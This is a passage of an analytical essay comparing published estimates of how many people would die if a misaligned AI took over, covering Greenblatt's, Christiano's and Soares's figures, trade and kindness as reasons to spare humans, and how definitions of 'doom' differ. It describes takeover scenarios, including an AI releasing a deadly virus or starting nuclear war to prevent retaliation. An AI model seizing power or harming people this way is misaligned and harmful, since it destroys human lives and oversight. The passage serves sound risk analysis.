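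The first is industrial expansion. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it, but that preventing it would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight reason to spare people, either because it cares a little about them or because someone rewards it for doing so. He gives a 20% chance that a slight reason isn't enough, because the AI might be too impatient to wait a month, be racing other AIs, or neglect such a small priority. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that the AI prevents the deaths. He raises this a little because some AIs would care a lot more and others wouldn't want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, which includes a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

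The second is an AI that wants people dead, or wants to change them so much that it effectively kills them. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. The third is the takeover itself. If expansion doesn't wipe everyone out, he expects the takeover to kill a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

The three chances of extinction add up to a little under 25%, which he rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects 35% of people to die on average, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

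In the LessWrong comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt gave a 35% chance that the AI itself cares enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of its resources on keeping people alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive to spend that much, as long as the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers it more to do something else. Asked how much of his hope came from each, he guessed 60% from trade and 40% from kindness. In 2024 he had agreed that kindness was more likely than a trade to save people. His view may have changed partly because his figure for trade now covers ordinary sales to aliens as well as insurance between distant civilisations.

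He also became more pessimistic, now putting the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at about 35%. His figure for kindness varied too. In another comment on the same post, he had put it at roughly 50%.

Two readers who had followed the argument gave much lower odds:

| Reason the AI spares people | Greenblatt | LessWrong commenter | Reader on Redwood's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares slightly | 35% | At most about 25%, and personally much lower | 1% |
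| Trade | 75%, if it cares about trade and nobody outbids | Not above 50%, and under 1% except for doubts about the model | 1% for humans in other branches, 5–10% for aliens |
| Any of these | About 85% | | At most 10–15% |

The reader on Redwood's site thought that if alignment had gone well enough for an AI to care about people in themselves, there would have been no takeover. This is a good reason to expect less kindness from the AIs that take over than from AIs in general. Greenblatt answered that a small preference for respecting what existing creatures want could easily appear without any serious effort at alignment. Christiano had been even more hopeful in 2023. He could see putting the chance that an AI would care a little about the civilisation that made it at 50%, but not at 10%, though he counted dislike as well as kindness.

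In a Twitter reply that someone copied into the LessWrong thread, Soares agreed that a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and leave humans, at best, as something like zoo animals. He was sceptical of the probability he took Greenblatt to be giving, "(>50%?)", that the AI would keep copies of people and sell them to aliens, which he considered a rather specific outcome. He also expected most versions of it to involve a step that people would call death. But Greenblatt's 75% covers any trade that gives the AI enough reason to keep people alive, so Soares was doubting a narrower claim. He gave no probability of his own. The title of his book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't give one either, and it is conditional on someone building superintelligence rather than on an AI taking over.

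### Why the figures can't be compared directly

Even the word "doom" has several meanings. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post was surprised that so many commenters doubted extinction, and asked whether "P(doom)" meant the chance of misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or of bad outcomes in general. In December 2025, *Quick polls on AGI doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked people for their definition, and about 80% of the 21 who answered didn't count disempowerment as doom. If an AI took over and left everyone unharmed on Earth, most of these respondents would say that doom had been avoided, while Habryka would say that humanity had lost nearly everything. So if one of them agreed with Habryka about every fact, their forecasts could still differ by the whole probability of such a takeover.

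People also disagree about whether an AI that scans people's brains without asking and revives them later has killed them. The commenter who gave 50% in 2023 excluded cases where the AI preserves people's brains and revives them, so would probably say no. Greenblatt counts it as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. Soares would call it death. The LessWrong commenter thought many people might come to accept being scanned once they understood their situation, and considered the question important. Greenblatt doubted that it made much difference to his numbers, because keeping people physically alive takes only slightly more resources.

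"Caring slightly" is also ambiguous. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper likes apples but always buys peaches. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, yet still choose an extra galaxy over saving them. Greenblatt replied that he meant a stronger kind of caring, in which the AI would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A person could consistently give the weak kind a 90% chance and the strong kind 10%.

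Matolcsi presented his argument as a strong case against the claim that "The AI will kill literally everyone with more than 80% probability". That figure could be the overall chance or the chance given an AI takeover. If the figure is the overall chance, someone who thinks a takeover is 35% likely must reject the claim, however ruthless they expect the AI to be. Someone who thinks a takeover is 85% likely can accept it only if they think a takeover would have more than a 94% chance of killing everyone (0.80 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.94). If the figure is the chance given a takeover, the likelihood of a takeover doesn't affect the claim. Matolcsi's argument is about what an AI does after taking over, so it bears most directly on the second reading.

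### Converting one 50% into another

Christiano and Greenblatt both give a figure of about 50% for what happens if AI takes over, but Christiano's is the chance that billions die, while Greenblatt's is the share of people who die, averaged over all the ways a takeover could go. If "billions" means at least two billion, Christiano's figure is the chance that at least a quarter of the world's population dies.

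Greenblatt estimates that everyone dies in 25% of takeovers and that an average of 35% of people die in the rest. If each of those other takeovers killed exactly 35%, every takeover would kill billions, and his answer to Christiano's question would be 100%. His answer would be lowest if a fraction x of the others killed almost everyone and the remainder killed just under a quarter, too few to count as billions. For the average to be 35%, x + 0.25(1 − x) must equal 0.35, so x is about 0.13. Those takeovers are 10% of the total, and adding the 25% that kill everyone gives a minimum of about 35%.

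Greenblatt's estimate is therefore consistent with a 35% to 100% chance that billions die, because an average death toll can't be converted into a probability without knowing how the deaths are spread across cases. He and Christiano may well agree, but their matching figures don't show that they do.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Greenblatt and the reader on Redwood's site use definitions similar enough for a rough comparison. If kindness and trade are independent, the chance that the AI has at least one reason to spare people is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, by Greenblatt's later figures, close to the 85% in his original post. Under the same assumption, the reader's figures give about 10%, taking 9% for all forms of trade together, which is about 74 percentage points lower than Greenblatt's.

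Trade accounts for more than half of the gap, but the exact amount depends on which of Greenblatt's figures the reader adopts first. It accounts for 43 points if the reader starts with his figure for kindness and 65 if the reader starts with his figure for trade.

But Greenblatt's 75% assumes that the AI cares about trade, which he said wasn't obvious, and that nobody outbids the people who want humans alive. If both conditions held only half the time, trade would give the AI enough reason to spare humans in about 38% of takeovers. The gap would shrink to about 50 points, with trade accounting for 19 to 28 of them and kindness for the rest. So trade explains between two-fifths and almost nine-tenths of the disagreement, depending mostly on these two conditions, for which Greenblatt gave no odds. His own split of 60% to 40% is within that range.

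The probabilities of kindness and trade aren't independent, as Greenblatt agreed. If creatures that become powerful rarely care what happens to weaker ones, the AI is less likely to be kind and aliens are less likely to trade for human survival. The LessWrong commenter suspected that most of their disagreement was about how natural niceness is. Someone who changed their mind about that would have to change both probabilities.

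The odds of alignment matter separately. For the overall chance that a takeover kills everyone, multiply the chance of a takeover by the chance that it kills everyone. The table does this with the two figures for takeover from 2024, and with Greenblatt's 25% for extinction and the roughly 90% that the reader's figures imply:

| | 25% of takeovers kill everyone | 90% of takeovers kill everyone |
|---|---|---|
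| Takeover 35% likely | 9% | 32% |
| Takeover 85% likely | 21% | 77% |

No one person gave the 77% figure, which combines Greenblatt's account of Soares with another reader's odds. Starting from 9%, a more pessimistic view of alignment multiplies the risk by 2.4, and a more pessimistic view of what the AI does afterwards multiplies it by 3.6, so the second disagreement affects the risk more. The two disagreements are linked, since trade weakens as takeovers become more likely.

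Violence during the takeover accounts for little of the disagreement about extinction but many of the predicted deaths. Greenblatt gives the takeover only a 5% chance of killing everyone, and several commenters thought he was too optimistic. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would do best to release a deadly virus as soon as it had enough robots, instead of waiting for humans to retaliate. Another expected an AI to start a nuclear war. Greenblatt thought that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of people, and that coups usually kill only a small part of a country's population. His critics answered that coup leaders, unlike an AI, need people to rule over.

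Matolcsi conceded that trade can do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Even if he is right about everything else, and every AI that takes over finds it worthwhile to keep people alive afterwards, the takeover would still kill a quarter of humanity on average by Greenblatt's figures, or about two billion people.
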